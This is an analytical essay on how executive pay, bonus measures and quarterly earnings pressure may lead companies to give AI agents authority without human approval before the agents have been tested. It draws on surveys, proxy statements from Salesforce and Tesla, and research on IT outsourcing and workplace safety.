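Allen suggests that surveys of executives may now overstate AI use, because senior leaders may feel pressure from above to report it as a sign of efficiency. When generative AI was new, staff had a reason to keep quiet about using it, because companies worried about its security. Allen doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If the pressure exists, it could also lead executives to approve AI use so that they have some to report.

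Optimism can produce the same behaviour as a bad bonus scheme. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, but the share expecting cuts over the following year had risen to 39%. A manager who overestimates the savings will delegate too early even with a perfectly designed contract, and a survey that records only the decision can't distinguish this manager from one who is chasing a bonus.

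Some forecasts have been much more accurate. TechInformed describes a paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis that compares businesses' expected use of AI with their actual use six months later. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it, and just over 21% were. But the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. Firms seem better at predicting whether they will use AI than at predicting what it will do for them.

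In McKinsey's survey, one in five respondents said that operating costs, including the charges for running AI models, had limited their organisation's use of AI. Such firms may be slow to give agents authority for reasons unrelated to their managers' time horizons.

### What the people answering can know

Yotzov and colleagues took unusual care to survey real executives. Paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, by one estimate as many as 80% of respondents. Respondents in the American and British panels are unpaid, and staff recruit them by telephone and confirm each person's position. Executives' forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment have also been close to the later results.

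These are real executives who know their business, but they may not know what their agents are allowed to do. Most are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. They use AI themselves for an average of about 1.5 hours a week, and 28% don't use it at all. An engineer set the agent's refund limit on a settings page. A finance chief knows last quarter's sales because the company spends a lot of money measuring them, but probably few companies have spent nearly as much on counting the actions that agents take without approval.

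In the census surveys of late 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents did not know whether their business used AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. If an employee connects an agent to a work account without telling anyone, executives will not include it in their survey answers. Such use makes surveys understate delegation, while the pressure Allen describes makes them overstate it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

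People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. The extra census questions had a response rate of about 10%. The sample is still huge, but its size wouldn't correct the bias if busy firms with many agents were less likely to reply. McKinsey's respondents tend to be senior. Of those who use AI in their work, 44% hold C-level posts such as chief executive or finance chief.

Articles about surveys can also introduce errors. Chief Executive's *C-Suite Survey Finds AI Already Cutting Jobs At One-Third Of Companies* puts the share of companies at 31%. But only 21.3% of the companies surveyed had cut frontline staff in 2025 for any reason, and the 31% appears to be the share of those companies that named AI as a factor. If so, about 7% of all the companies surveyed had cut frontline jobs and named AI as a factor. A board that believes a third of its rivals have already cut jobs because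 of AI may feel pressure to follow that the data do not justify.

The closest item to a question about approval in McKinsey's survey is whether the organisation has determined "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". A firm can answer yes whether it requires a person to approve every payment or only those above $50,000.

### The missing link to managers' pay

None of these surveys records both how much authority a firm's agents have and how the managers who granted it are paid, so researchers can't use any of them alone to test whether incentives speed up delegation.

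Yotzov and colleagues come closest to measuring managers' time horizons. They matched their British respondents to company accounts and found that firms with older directors were less likely to use AI, even after allowing for the firm's age and size. This would fit short-termism if directors near retirement avoid projects whose benefits come after they leave. But executives at those firms also used AI less in their own working week, which suggests that they may just be less familiar with it. The study also found more AI use at firms with higher average wages, but that average covers the whole payroll and can't be used to work out anyone's bonus.

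Finance chiefs would be good people to ask about how incentives affect the authority firms give to agents, since they usually know both the savings target and the bonus plan. In an article for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Baslandze and colleagues describe a survey of 734 senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, but it focuses on how AI affects productivity and jobs.

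Existing records could supply some of the missing data. Listed American companies publish how they pay their top executives, and suppliers such as Anthropic hold data on how often customers let agents act alone. Combining the two would raise confidentiality problems. It would also leave out managers such as the head of customer service, whose pay isn't in public filings and whose bonus may matter more than the chief executive's.

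McKinsey could start on a smaller scale with answers it already has. It asked whether employees' use of AI counts in their performance reviews and whether the organisation has decided when a person must check the output. Comparing the answers would show whether firms that reward AI use are less likely to have such a rule. The result would still be hard to interpret, because firms that manage AI well may adopt more practices of every kind. The organisations earning the most from AI were more likely than others to report both of these.

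## Executive pay

Listed American companies describe their top executives' pay in a proxy statement, a document they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Chief executives seldom set an AI agent's refund limit, but they set the savings targets passed down to the person who does. They have a reason to choose targets that raise their own pay.

### What each part of the package rewards

Most executive pay packages combine a salary, an annual bonus, shares and options. Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce, has all four, according to the company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Salesforce sells Agentforce, software that other companies use to run AI agents. The table covers the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

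| Part | What it depends on | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, $1.55m | Staying in the job | None |
| Annual bonus, $3.6m | Half on subscription and support revenue, half on operating income | One year |
| Performance shares, two-thirds of the share-based pay | Half on shareholder return compared with other large companies, half on revenue growth plus profit margin | Three years |
| Performance options, one-third of the share-based pay | Revenue from AI and data products sets the number, and the share price sets their value | One year for the number, then four years of vesting |

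A chief executive paid only a salary has reason to be cautious, because they gain little if a gamble succeeds and may lose their job if it fails. An annual bonus rewards results that arrive within the year. How the bonus measure is defined also matters. Salesforce's version of operating income, for example, excludes charges under its restructuring plan. If a company that based bonuses on such a measure replaced staff with AI agents, the lower wage bill would raise the bonus, but severance pay recorded as a restructuring charge would not reduce it.

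A single project has little effect on a chief executive's bonus. If Salesforce's operating income beats its target by about $140m (1%), Benioff's bonus rises by about $52,000 (1.5% of the target bonus). A project that saved $10m would therefore bring him less than $4,000, or about 0.04% of the saving, compared with 1% for the manager in the invented example of early delegation. A department head whose bonus depends on one team's costs may have a much bigger personal stake in an agent than the chief executive.

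Shares make an executive a part-owner, who loses money when the price falls. Of all the parts of the pay package, they best align the executive's interests with those of other shareholders, although they give no direct reason to care about harm to people outside the firm. The incentive also ends when the executive sells the shares. Benioff's performance shares vest in March 2028, so a failure discovered in 2029 would lose him money on them only if he still held them.

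### Why options reward risk

An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. If the strike price is $100 and the shares reach $105, the holder gains $5. If the shares fall below $100, the holder doesn't buy, so a fall to $20 is no worse for the holder than a fall to $50.

In a hypothetical example, a company's shares trade at $100, and its chief executive can either test an AI agent for a year or let it act without approval now. Testing first would certainly raise the share price to $103. Delegating now has a 90% chance of raising it to $105 and a 10% chance of causing a failure that cuts it to $50.

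| | Test first | Delegate now, no failure | Delegate now, failure | Average from delegating now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One share | $103 | $105 | $50 | $99.50 |
| Option with a $100 strike price | $3 | $5 | $0 | $4.50 |
| Option with a $40 strike price | $63 | $65 | $10 | $59.50 |

Delegating now costs shareholders an average of $3.50 a share but earns the holder of the $100 option an average of $1.50 more. If the failure would instead cut the share price to $20, the average value of a share falls by another $3, while the option holder's average payoff stays at $4.50.

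The holder of the option with a $40 strike price would rather test first, like the shareholders, because a failure would reduce the option's value. The temptation to delegate without testing is greatest when the strike price is close to or above the share price. An option with a $104 strike price would be worth nothing if the company tested first, and could pay off only if the company delegated now.

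Chief executives often have much of their wealth in one company, which can make them more cautious about risk than shareholders with diversified holdings. A cautious person may prefer a certain $3 to a 90% chance of $5, for example. Boards grant stock options partly to offset this caution. Options can lead some executives to give an AI agent authority without testing it, but they may also lead others to stop delaying an agent that has already passed its tests.

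Benioff's options show that a low share price can cancel the reward for meeting an AI target. Salesforce's revenue from AI and data products reached $2.9bn on an annual basis, above the $2bn needed for the maximum award, so he earned twice the target number of options, at a strike price of $280.62. In May 2026 the data service Boardroom Alpha, on its page for Salesforce's *Additional Proxy Materials* (2026), put the one-year return to shareholders at −31.4%. That loss left the shares far below the strike price, so exercising the options would have gained him nothing.

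### How many companies tie pay to AI

Very few companies have an AI target of any kind for their executives. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed the proxy statements of about 2,500 companies and found that 65 of them, or 2.6%, disclosed some role for AI in executive incentive plans (Cockle and Haggerty, 2026, *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy*). Of the 65, 57% included AI in a broader goal such as business transformation, 29% considered it when judging an executive's individual performance, and 14%, or about nine companies, used an explicit AI metric. An earlier Pearl Meyer count, based on statements filed in 2026, found 58 companies and about seven explicit metrics (Haggerty, *AI in Incentive Plans*). Both counts cover only what companies disclose about their top few executives, and proposed cuts to pay disclosure could make the counts harder to repeat.

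*AI as a Performance Metric*, by Batish and Gordon, describes several executive pay plans, some of which reward selling AI or building a business on it. Juniper Networks gave a 10% weight in its annual bonus plan to winning AI business in networking, and the drug developer Recursion gave about 16.7% to leading the use of data and AI in its field. Cognizant, an IT services company, had a goal for developing generative AI. An executive can meet goals like these without letting an AI agent do anything inside the company.

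Qorvo's plan is more closely related to delegation. The chipmaker gave a 20% weight to exploring and deploying AI tools that make the organisation more productive. This goal was part of share awards meant to reward long-term performance, but Qorvo measured it over a single year. Batish and Gordon attribute this to how quickly AI changes, which makes it hard to set targets several years ahead.

Ralph Lauren announced in June 2025 that AI measures would replace citizenship and sustainability measures in its executive bonus plan for fiscal 2026. Like the old measures, the new ones were to adjust the bonus up or down, based on executives' AI literacy and their success in enabling the use of AI. Teaching executives about AI gives them little reason to delegate early, and might make them more careful. The removal of the old measures is more worrying, because citizenship and sustainability measures,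 however vague, are among the few parts of a bonus that can take account of harm to outsiders. Haggerty describes an industrial company that similarly replaced an environmental and social component with a metric for AI adoption and use, weighted at about 5%.

Firms can also set AI goals that reward restraint. At another organisation in Haggerty's review, an executive's individual goals include setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks. These goals are harder to score than the number of tools in use, so the multitask problem applies here too. Haggerty warns that tying pay to a deployment metric may reward executives for rolling out tools that nobody really uses.

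Salesforce has since gone further than any of these companies. In its options for fiscal 2027, half of the performance measure is AI and data revenue and the other half is "Agentic Work Units", as Ervine (2026) reports in *AI Metrics in Practice*. Each unit is a discrete task that an AI agent carries out in live use on the company's platform, and Salesforce had counted 2.4 billion of them. Its board wanted to measure how much customers use the agents, since revenue reflects only what they have signed up to pay.

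The number of tasks that agents complete doesn't measure their authority, but waiting for approval slows them down. If Salesforce made it easier for customers to switch off approvals, its agents would probably complete more tasks, and its executives would earn more options. The customers' own staff, who wouldn't receive those options, would decide whether to keep the approval step.

### Tesla's award to Elon Musk

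The clearest case of pay tied to the deployment of autonomous systems is Tesla's September 2025 award to its chief executive, Elon Musk. Shareholders approved it that November with about 77% of the vote, excluding abstentions. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, contains the full agreement.

Tesla's award to Elon Musk consists of 423.7 million shares in 12 equal blocks. To earn the first block, Musk must bring Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 operational goals. Each further block requires a higher market value and one more goal, up to $8.5 trillion and all 12 goals. Eight of the goals are levels of annual profit before interest, tax and certain other costs, starting at $50bn. The other four are product goals. One is to have delivered 20 million vehicles, and the other three involve AI.

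| Goal | What counts | How much human control it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million active subscriptions to driving software | Paid access to a system with "autonomous or similar functionality" | A driver can supervise the whole journey |
| 1 million robots delivered | Any mobile product that uses AI, except vehicles | No minimum level of autonomy |
| 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation | Vehicles that carry passengers with no human driver on board | Staff can supervise remotely |

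The robotaxi goal comes closest to paying an executive for removing a person from the decision. A subscription count is a much weaker measure of authority. Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions in October 2026, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*, points out that the figure includes people who bought the software outright. The award's definition allows this because it counts a single payment for indefinite access as a subscription.

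None of the 12 goals measures safety. Once Tesla meets a goal, it counts permanently. If Tesla averaged a million robotaxis over three months and then withdrew them all after a series of accidents, that goal would still count towards Musk's shares. The accidents could cost him money only in other ways, such as by lowering the share price or preventing Tesla from reaching its profit goals.

Musk could also earn eight of the award's 12 blocks without meeting any of the AI goals, if Tesla meets all eight profit goals and its market value reaches $5.5 trillion. From September 2028, he can earn blocks on market value alone if something outside Tesla's control, such as regulation, seriously hinders one of the three AI goals. This exception gives him less reason to press regulators for early approval, but also less reason to collect the safety evidence that might persuade them. Every block depends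 on market value, however, and Tesla may not reach the values required unless investors believe in its robots and robotaxis.

Like an option, the award pays Musk only for gains above $334.09, the share price on the day of the grant. Each dollar above that adds about $35m to the value of a block, and below it the block is worth nothing. This encourages risk-taking, but the long wait for the shares discourages it. Blocks that Musk earns in the first five years don't vest until March 2033, later ones vest in September 2035, and he generally can't sell any of the shares until at least five years after earning them. If Tesla put robotaxis on the road too early in 2027 and the harm became clear in 2030, he would still have a lot to lose.

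### Why ordinary measures matter more

Tesla and Salesforce sell autonomous systems, so their pay plans are weak evidence about executives' incentives at a retailer or an insurer that uses agents for its own work. Executives at companies like these mostly earn their incentive pay on profit, revenue and shareholder return. In *What Companies Reward*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board, Hodgson and Jones found that just over half of large American companies mixed financial and nonfinancial measures in their annual bonus plans in 2025. Financial measures typically carried 70% to 75% of the weight in those plans, and long-term plans relied on them even more heavily.

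Strategic and individual goals usually determine 20% to 30% of an executive's bonus, and AI goals make up only a portion of that, according to Noah Kaplan of the pay consultancy FW Cook, quoted in Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*. Kaplan thinks most companies use AI goals to signal that AI is important rather than to pay for particular results.

A chief executive's shares can reward giving authority to AI agents more than a bonus tied to AI adoption does. Suppose letting agents act without approval saves a company $10m a year after tax, and investors expect the saving to last and value the company at 15 times its earnings. Its market value then rises by $150m. A chief executive who owns 0.5% of the shares gains $750,000, whether or not the pay plan includes an AI measure. If the same person has a target bonus of $2m, with 5% of it tied to AI adoption, meeting the adoption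 target pays $100,000.

Haggerty, a consultant at Pearl Meyer, notes that companies without an AI metric probably expect the benefits of AI to show up in their existing measures. Haggerty and a colleague, Cockle, also warn that adding a metric may reward the same result twice. A board that removed every AI goal from its executives' pay would therefore leave most of the incentive to delegate to AI agents in place.

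The main objection is that an AI goal with a small weight in executive pay can still have a large effect lower in the company. A chief executive with $100,000 at stake may set AI usage targets for thousands of staff, and those targets may shape what engineers and department heads do. Kaplan's description of AI goals as signals fits this account better than it fits a theory that the money itself motivates executives. But the chief executive might well have set the same targets to please investors, and nobody has compared similar companies with and without AI goals to find out.

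AI may also change executive pay in ways that counts of AI metrics don't capture. Kaplan expects that uncertainty about AI will make three-year profit targets harder to set, and that boards may return to share-price measures and stock options, which don't require a forecast. More executives would then have pay that rewards risk while their companies are deciding how much authority to give agents. This could affect delegation more than a 5% adoption metric would.

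### Options and the outsourcing of IT

The closest direct evidence on executive pay and the handover of operations comes from the 1990s, when many large companies paid contractors to take over their computer systems. Hall and Liedtka (2005), in *Financial Performance, CEO Compensation, and Large-Scale Information Technology Outsourcing Decisions*, studied 51 firms that announced plans between 1993 and 2001 to outsource all or a large part of their information technology (IT). They used logistic regression to estimate how different factors changed the odds that a firm would outsource.

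Hall and Liedtka found that the chief executive's stock options and overall mix of pay had a statistically significant influence on the decision to outsource IT. Poor company performance, poor cost control and a short-term need for cash also had an influence, but they found no evidence that firms outsourced to reduce their debt. They describe the link with pay as the first evidence of a relationship between managers' self-interest and IT outsourcing, and conclude that chief executives consider factors unrelated to the cost or quality of IT.

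Statistical significance means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the influence could still be modest. Suppose a company has a 2% chance of outsourcing its IT in a given year, and a change in the chief executive's pay doubles the odds. The chance rises to just under 4%, so the company will still almost certainly keep its IT department that year.

The pay also may not have caused the decision. Hall and Liedtka's regressions use fixed effects, which remove differences that stay constant within each group of observations being compared, but not something that changes just before the decision. A board that wants drastic cuts may hire a new chief executive, pay that person largely in options and expect them to outsource the IT department. The options and the outsourcing would then both result from the board's plan. Controlling for poor performance partly solves this problem, but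 a board can also want drastic cuts at a company that is doing well.

IT outsourcing is a reasonable but loose comparison for giving authority to AI agents. In both cases a company gives up direct control of some work in the hope of lower costs, and may lose the staff who could take the work back. But outsourcing a whole IT department is a single large decision that a chief executive makes personally, while an agent's authority usually grows through many small decisions by people whose pay Hall and Liedtka didn't study. A contractor, unlike an agent, can also be sued for breaking its contract.

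### Long-term pay, vesting and investment

Studies of IT investment suggest that executives with longer time horizons spend more on technology. *Do CEO's Long-Term Performance Incentives Induce IT Investments* (Saldanha, Waegelein and colleagues, 2015) compared 173 American firms using a survey of IT budgets from 2007 and 2008. The firms spent an average of 5.3% of their sales on IT. Spending was higher at firms with a long-term performance plan, which pays executives for meeting accounting targets over three to five years, and at firms that gave the chief executive a larger share of pay in long-term forms.

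The differences look small. The estimate for having a long-term pay plan is 0.12. If this is a percentage of sales, like the IT budget, a firm with $1bn in sales and such a plan would spend about $1.2m more on IT, on top of a typical budget of $53m. A 22-percentage-point increase in the long-term share of the chief executive's pay, a typical difference between firms, would be associated with about $0.8m more. Saldanha and colleagues observed each firm only once and accept that their results show an association rather than a cause. Firms with big ambitions for technology may be the ones that choose long-term pay.

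The link between long-term pay plans and IT spending was stronger in high-tech industries but weaker in industries that IT was transforming. Saldanha and colleagues had predicted the weaker link, partly because executives in such industries feel pressure to copy their rivals, whatever their pay plans reward. If AI agents are transforming an industry, pay may explain less about how fast its firms adopt them, and pressure to copy rivals may explain more.

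In a larger study of more than 300 American firms over seven years, *How the Locus of Uncertainty Shapes the Influence of CEO Long-term Compensation*, Saldanha, Andrade Rojas and colleagues (2024) again found that long-term pay was associated with more IT investment, especially when competition made the future uncertain. In an exploratory analysis, long-term pay was also associated with a more risk-oriented mindset in the firm. This complicates the idea that longer horizons make executives careful. "Long-term" pay often includes options, and an executive can have both a long horizon and a taste for risk.

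Neither study measured whether firms tested their systems before relying on them. Higher IT spending could pay for better testing or for a faster rollout without any testing.

Research on vesting gives stronger evidence about cause. Boards mostly fix vesting dates years in advance, so a firm's current opportunities are unlikely to explain them. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, found that firms increased their spending on research and equipment more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares and options were about to vest. An executive who can soon sell has a reason to support the share price now, and cutting investment raises reported profit at once.

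Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied hundreds of American firms that let executives exercise their options early in the mid-2000s to avoid a charge against reported profit under a new accounting rule. The date the rule took effect for each firm depended on when its fiscal year ended, which has little to do with its need to invest. After the options vested early, firms cut investment and reported higher short-term earnings, and their chief executives later sold more shares.

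Both vesting studies are about spending, so they apply most directly to managers who wait too long, like the one in the earlier example who put off the $12m connection. Letting a cheap agent act without approval costs almost nothing, so a chief executive whose shares vest in June would have a reason to allow it before then and postpone the testing until afterwards.

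## Quarterly reporting and earnings targets

Executives whose shares are about to vest want a high share price by a particular date. Quarterly results give managers of listed companies a similar deadline, whether or not they have shares to sell. Critics who blame "quarterly reporting" for the resulting short-termism often confuse the legal duty to report with outside analysts' forecasts and the company's own predictions.

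### The legal duty, the forecasts and the guidance

Listed American companies must file a Form 10-Q report within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters of their financial year. It contains financial statements, which an outside accountant reviews but does not audit, and describes any material changes in the company's risks and financial controls. The requirement dates from 1970, according to *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), in which the Securities and Exchange Commission proposes to loosen it. From 1955 until 1970, most companies had to give investors only a short half-yearly report on sales and profit between annual reports.

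Analysts at banks and research firms predict each company's earnings per share for the coming quarter, and investors judge the result against these forecasts. A company that earns 97 cents a share when analysts expected a dollar has missed the forecast, even if it earned only 80 cents a year earlier.

Guidance is a company's own forecast of its results. It is voluntary, and analysts rely on it, so executives who give it help set the target that investors will hold them to.

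Most large companies announce their results in an earnings release, often before they file Form 10-Q. The SEC treats these releases as voluntary. It found that larger companies issued one with 92% of their quarterly and annual reports, compared with 56% for smaller companies. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News. So Why Keep It?* describes research on 240,000 filings, in which markets barely reacted to most 10-Qs unless they came with the earnings release. The pressure on managers therefore comes mainly from the earnings release and how the results compare with the forecast, and much less from the 10-Q.

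### Borrowing from next year's earnings

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that this pressure can lead managers to raise this year's profit at next year's expense even when investors are not fooled. Many economists had doubted that the pressure harms companies. They reasoned that investors know managers like to flatter their results, so a manager would gain nothing by doing this.

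In Stein's model, a firm's natural earnings in each period, $n_t$, are partly lasting and partly luck. The manager can add an amount $b_t$ by borrowing from the next period's earnings, for instance by cancelling a profitable investment. The firm then reports

$$e_t = n_t + b_t - c(b_{t-1})$$

where $c(b_{t-1})$ is what the previous period's borrowing costs it now. If $r$ is the discount rate, the first dollar borrowed costs $1+r$ dollars a period later and each further dollar costs more, so the firm does best when its manager never borrows. Investors see $e_t$ but not $b_t$, and they use it to forecast the firm's later earnings. The manager cares about today's share price because she will sell a fraction $\pi$ of her shares at that price. Stein notes that fear of a takeover, or a need to issue new shares, would have the same effect.

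She keeps borrowing until the last dollar costs the firm this much in the next period:

$$c'(b) = \frac{1+r}{1-\pi}\left(1+\frac{\pi\alpha}{r}\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight that investors give to current earnings in their forecasts. If the manager sells no shares, $\pi$ is zero and she borrows nothing from future earnings. If $r$ = 10%, $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\pi$ = 10%, an extra dollar of earnings adds $5 to the company's market value, because investors expect half of it to recur every year. She will give up as much as $1.83 next year to report one more dollar now, although the firm loses whenever the cost is above $1.10.

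Investors can work out how much a manager in her position will borrow from future earnings, and they deduct it from what she reports. The share price is therefore right on average, and the borrowing gains her nothing. But she can't safely stop, because investors would make the same deduction from uninflated earnings and conclude that the firm was doing badly. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers reported honestly and investors trusted them, but a manager would then have a reason to exploit that trust.

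The argument depends on investors being unable to see what the manager has sacrificed. They can see whether a company builds a factory, but Stein gives examples of investments they can't see, such as extra spending on looking after clients, which builds loyalty over years but looks like a rise in operating costs. Paying clerks to recheck an AI agent's refunds is a similar investment, because it gives the firm knowledge it will use later while the accounts show only the clerks' wages.

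Jensen, Meckling's co-author on the agency problem, took the opposite view of share prices. He argued that managers become short-sighted when they own little stock and earn bonuses for accounting profit, or when they misunderstand what drives the share price. If so, a chief executive with a large shareholding should resist giving AI agents authority early, because the risk of failure lowers the company's value. This is persuasive if investors know how well the company has tested its agent, but they usually don't, so the price can't fall when the company skips the tests.

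Stein's model also implies that the pressure varies between companies. A start-up's current earnings reveal little about its future, so $\alpha$ is low and its managers gain little by inflating earnings. At a mature retailer or insurer, this year's profit is a good guide to next year's. Managers at such companies may therefore feel more pressure to take quick savings from AI agents than managers at young technology companies do, even if their companies are slower to adopt the technology.

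### How delegation enters the accounts

Suppose a listed retailer with 100 million shares employs 400 people to approve its AI agents' actions, each costing $60,000 a year. At the start of a quarter, it lets the agents act without approval, and the 400 employees leave immediately with severance pay totalling $5m. Software and computing costs rise by $1.5m a quarter because the company buys an automated check and the agents handle more work. The table ignores tax, and all the figures are invented.

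| | First quarter | Each later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | +$6m | +$6m |
| Extra software and computing | −$1.5m | −$1.5m |
| Severance | −$5m | None |
| Lost capacity to check the agents | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Effect on official earnings per share | −0.5 cents | +4.5 cents |
| Effect on adjusted earnings per share | +4.5 cents | +4.5 cents |

Adjusted earnings exclude costs that the company regards as unusual, often including severance. Stein points out that separating costs that will not recur helps investors to forecast. But as with bonus measures that exclude restructuring charges, the adjusted figure includes the savings but not the severance. If the retailer was heading for adjusted earnings of 97 cents a share and analysts expected a dollar, removing the approvals lifts earnings slightly above the analysts' forecast.

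Quarterly accounts don't show the lost capacity to check AI agents' work, because companies do not record a trained workforce as an asset and so have nothing to write down when those workers leave. Companies also don't book losses from accidents that have not happened, so a 10% chance of a $150m failure does not reduce this quarter's profit.

A manager who wants to cut the wage bill in time for the results has to act early in the quarter. If the retailer removed the approvals in the last week, it would save at most a week's wages, or about half a cent a share, and less if the staff were entitled to notice. Late in the quarter, delegation helps mainly when the company is a fraction of a cent short of its earnings target, when the checkers are temporary staff whom it can send home that day, or when the agent affects sales. For example, letting a sales agent approve its own discounts in the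 final week could bring forward orders that customers would otherwise have placed next month at full price. Late delegation could also let the company promise higher earnings in its guidance for the next quarter.

A quarterly target has the opposite effect on a project that costs money before it saves any. In the earlier example, connecting an agent to a firm's systems cost $12m. American accounting rules let companies spread some of the cost of installing software over several years, but they have to count staff training and data conversion as expenses immediately. If those account for $8m over two quarters, they reduce each quarter's earnings by 4 cents a share. A manager who expects to beat the forecast by a cent has a reason to delay the project, unless she can persuade investors to treat the cost as a one-off.

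### Evidence from executives and from changes in the law

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked 400 executives about such choices for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), which the SEC cites in its proposal, and 78% were willing to give up at least a small amount of long-term value for smoother earnings. People seldom exaggerate behaviour that makes them look bad, so the true share could be higher. But the executives reported what they would do, not what they had done, and early delegation may put far more than a small amount of value at risk. An executive who would postpone repairs to smooth earnings might still refuse a known 10% chance of a $150m failure, though she is more likely to accept that risk if nobody has measured it.

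Pressure to smooth earnings could exist under any reporting calendar. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) tests whether the calendar itself matters by studying the years between 1950 and 1970, when American firms moved from annual to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in investment at firms that began reporting more often with the change at other firms over the same years. For example, if investment fell from 8% to 7% of assets in the first group and stayed at 8% in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of one percentage point. The comparison removes the influence of recessions and anything else that affected both groups equally.

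Kraft and colleagues found that more frequent reporting was associated with a large fall in investment. Their further tests suggested that the best explanation was short-termism, rather than closer scrutiny stopping managers from wasting money. Fu and colleagues, whose work the SEC also summarises, found less innovation at firms that reported more often. In an earlier study of the same era, however, they found that such firms could raise money from shareholders more cheaply. A firm can therefore benefit from frequent reports even if they also make its managers more short-sighted.

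Britain made quarterly statements compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal studied both changes and found that compulsory quarterly reporting had no statistically significant effect on firms' investment. But it did increase the number of analysts following British companies, and companies that gave up quarterly reports after 2014 lost some of that coverage.

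The difference in the reports' content probably explains much of the gap between the American and British results. The British rule required only a description of the firm's position and performance and an explanation of important events. Many firms published no quarterly sales or earnings figures, so their managers had no published quarterly number to reach by cutting spending. The short American half-yearly form of 1955 required both sales and net income.

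The British changes were also smaller in practice than in law. By 2007, executives at large British companies already dealt with professional investors and constant news, so an extra statement added less pressure than a new report would have in 1955. Many companies kept reporting quarterly after the duty ended. Only about 40% of companies in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed firms, had moved to half-yearly reports by 2017, according to the Cato Institute (2026), an American think tank that favours less regulation.

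Results from other countries are mixed too. The SEC cites a study of Singapore by Kajüter and colleagues, who compared firms on either side of the size threshold for compulsory quarterly reports and found no sign of short-sighted investment. Ernstberger and colleagues found that European firms that had to switch from half-yearly to quarterly reports became more likely to boost their earnings by producing too much or by cutting discretionary expenses, such as advertising and training.

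The European result is more relevant to AI agents than the findings on investment, because testing an agent is an operating expense. Stein warned in 1989 that managers are least likely to cut the investments that accounts measure best, such as plant and equipment. A study can therefore find no effect on recorded investment even when managers are cutting things that nobody records.

### Injuries at firms that just meet their forecasts

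Workplace safety is the closest parallel to checking AI agents that researchers have measured. A firm that skips safety training or asks people to work faster saves money now and makes an accident more likely. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched official injury records from individual workplaces with the earnings of the companies that owned them. Their sample contained 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms and excluded finance and regulated industries.

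Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a firm met or just beat analysts' forecasts, Caskey and Ozel wrote in an article about the study. OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that, in data from 2002 to 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured each year at these firms, compared with about one in 27 at others.

Firms that just met their forecasts had more injuries than firms that missed them and firms that beat them comfortably. The second comparison makes the result more convincing, because if success simply made workplaces busier and more dangerous, the firms that beat their forecasts comfortably should have had the most injuries. Caskey and Ozel also found that the extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and supervision.

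The study doesn't prove that managers knowingly traded safety for earnings. A late rush of orders could lift a firm just over its forecast and exhaust its workers without anyone deciding to cut a safeguard. The injury records are yearly, so they can't show whether the danger rose in the last weeks of a quarter. Researchers would struggle to repeat the study for AI agents. Injuries are common enough to count, but data from a few hundred firms might not reveal the same proportional increase in a rarer failure, such as a rise in its probability from 10% to 11.2%.

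Analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at firms that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers at firms with more analysts were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results. A manager may therefore be tempted to cut a safeguard to meet an analyst's forecast, but the analyst's questions make the cut harder to hide. Analysts can provide this check on the use of AI agents only if they know enough to ask which actions no longer need a person's approval.

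### The proposal for half-yearly reports

On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed to let companies replace their three Form 10-Qs with one half-yearly report, the new Form 10-S. Companies could choose between the two each year and would still file an annual report. Form 10-S would contain much the same information as Form 10-Q, but for six months instead of three, and the rules on adjusted earnings would still apply, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026).

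The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, wants more companies to go public and stay public. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, Atkins (2026) argued that rigid rules had stopped companies and investors from choosing the reporting frequency that suits them. The SEC estimates that a company spends $330,000 a year on three Form 10-Qs and would spend $132,000 on one Form 10-S. Switching would save the retailer with 100 million shares $198,000, or about a fifth of a cent a share.

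FCLTGlobal, a group that promotes long-term investing, supports the change because it believes the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey of 183 listed companies, 75% thought that they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reporting.

Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, counted more than 170,000 original letters to the SEC by August 8, and 99.5% of them opposed the proposal, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The letter writers were not a random sample, and campaigners had urged people to write. A survey by the CFA Institute, the professional body for analysts and portfolio managers, is a better guide to professional opinion. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that 62% of the 2,500 analysts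 and portfolio managers surveyed opposed replacing quarterly filings with half-yearly ones.

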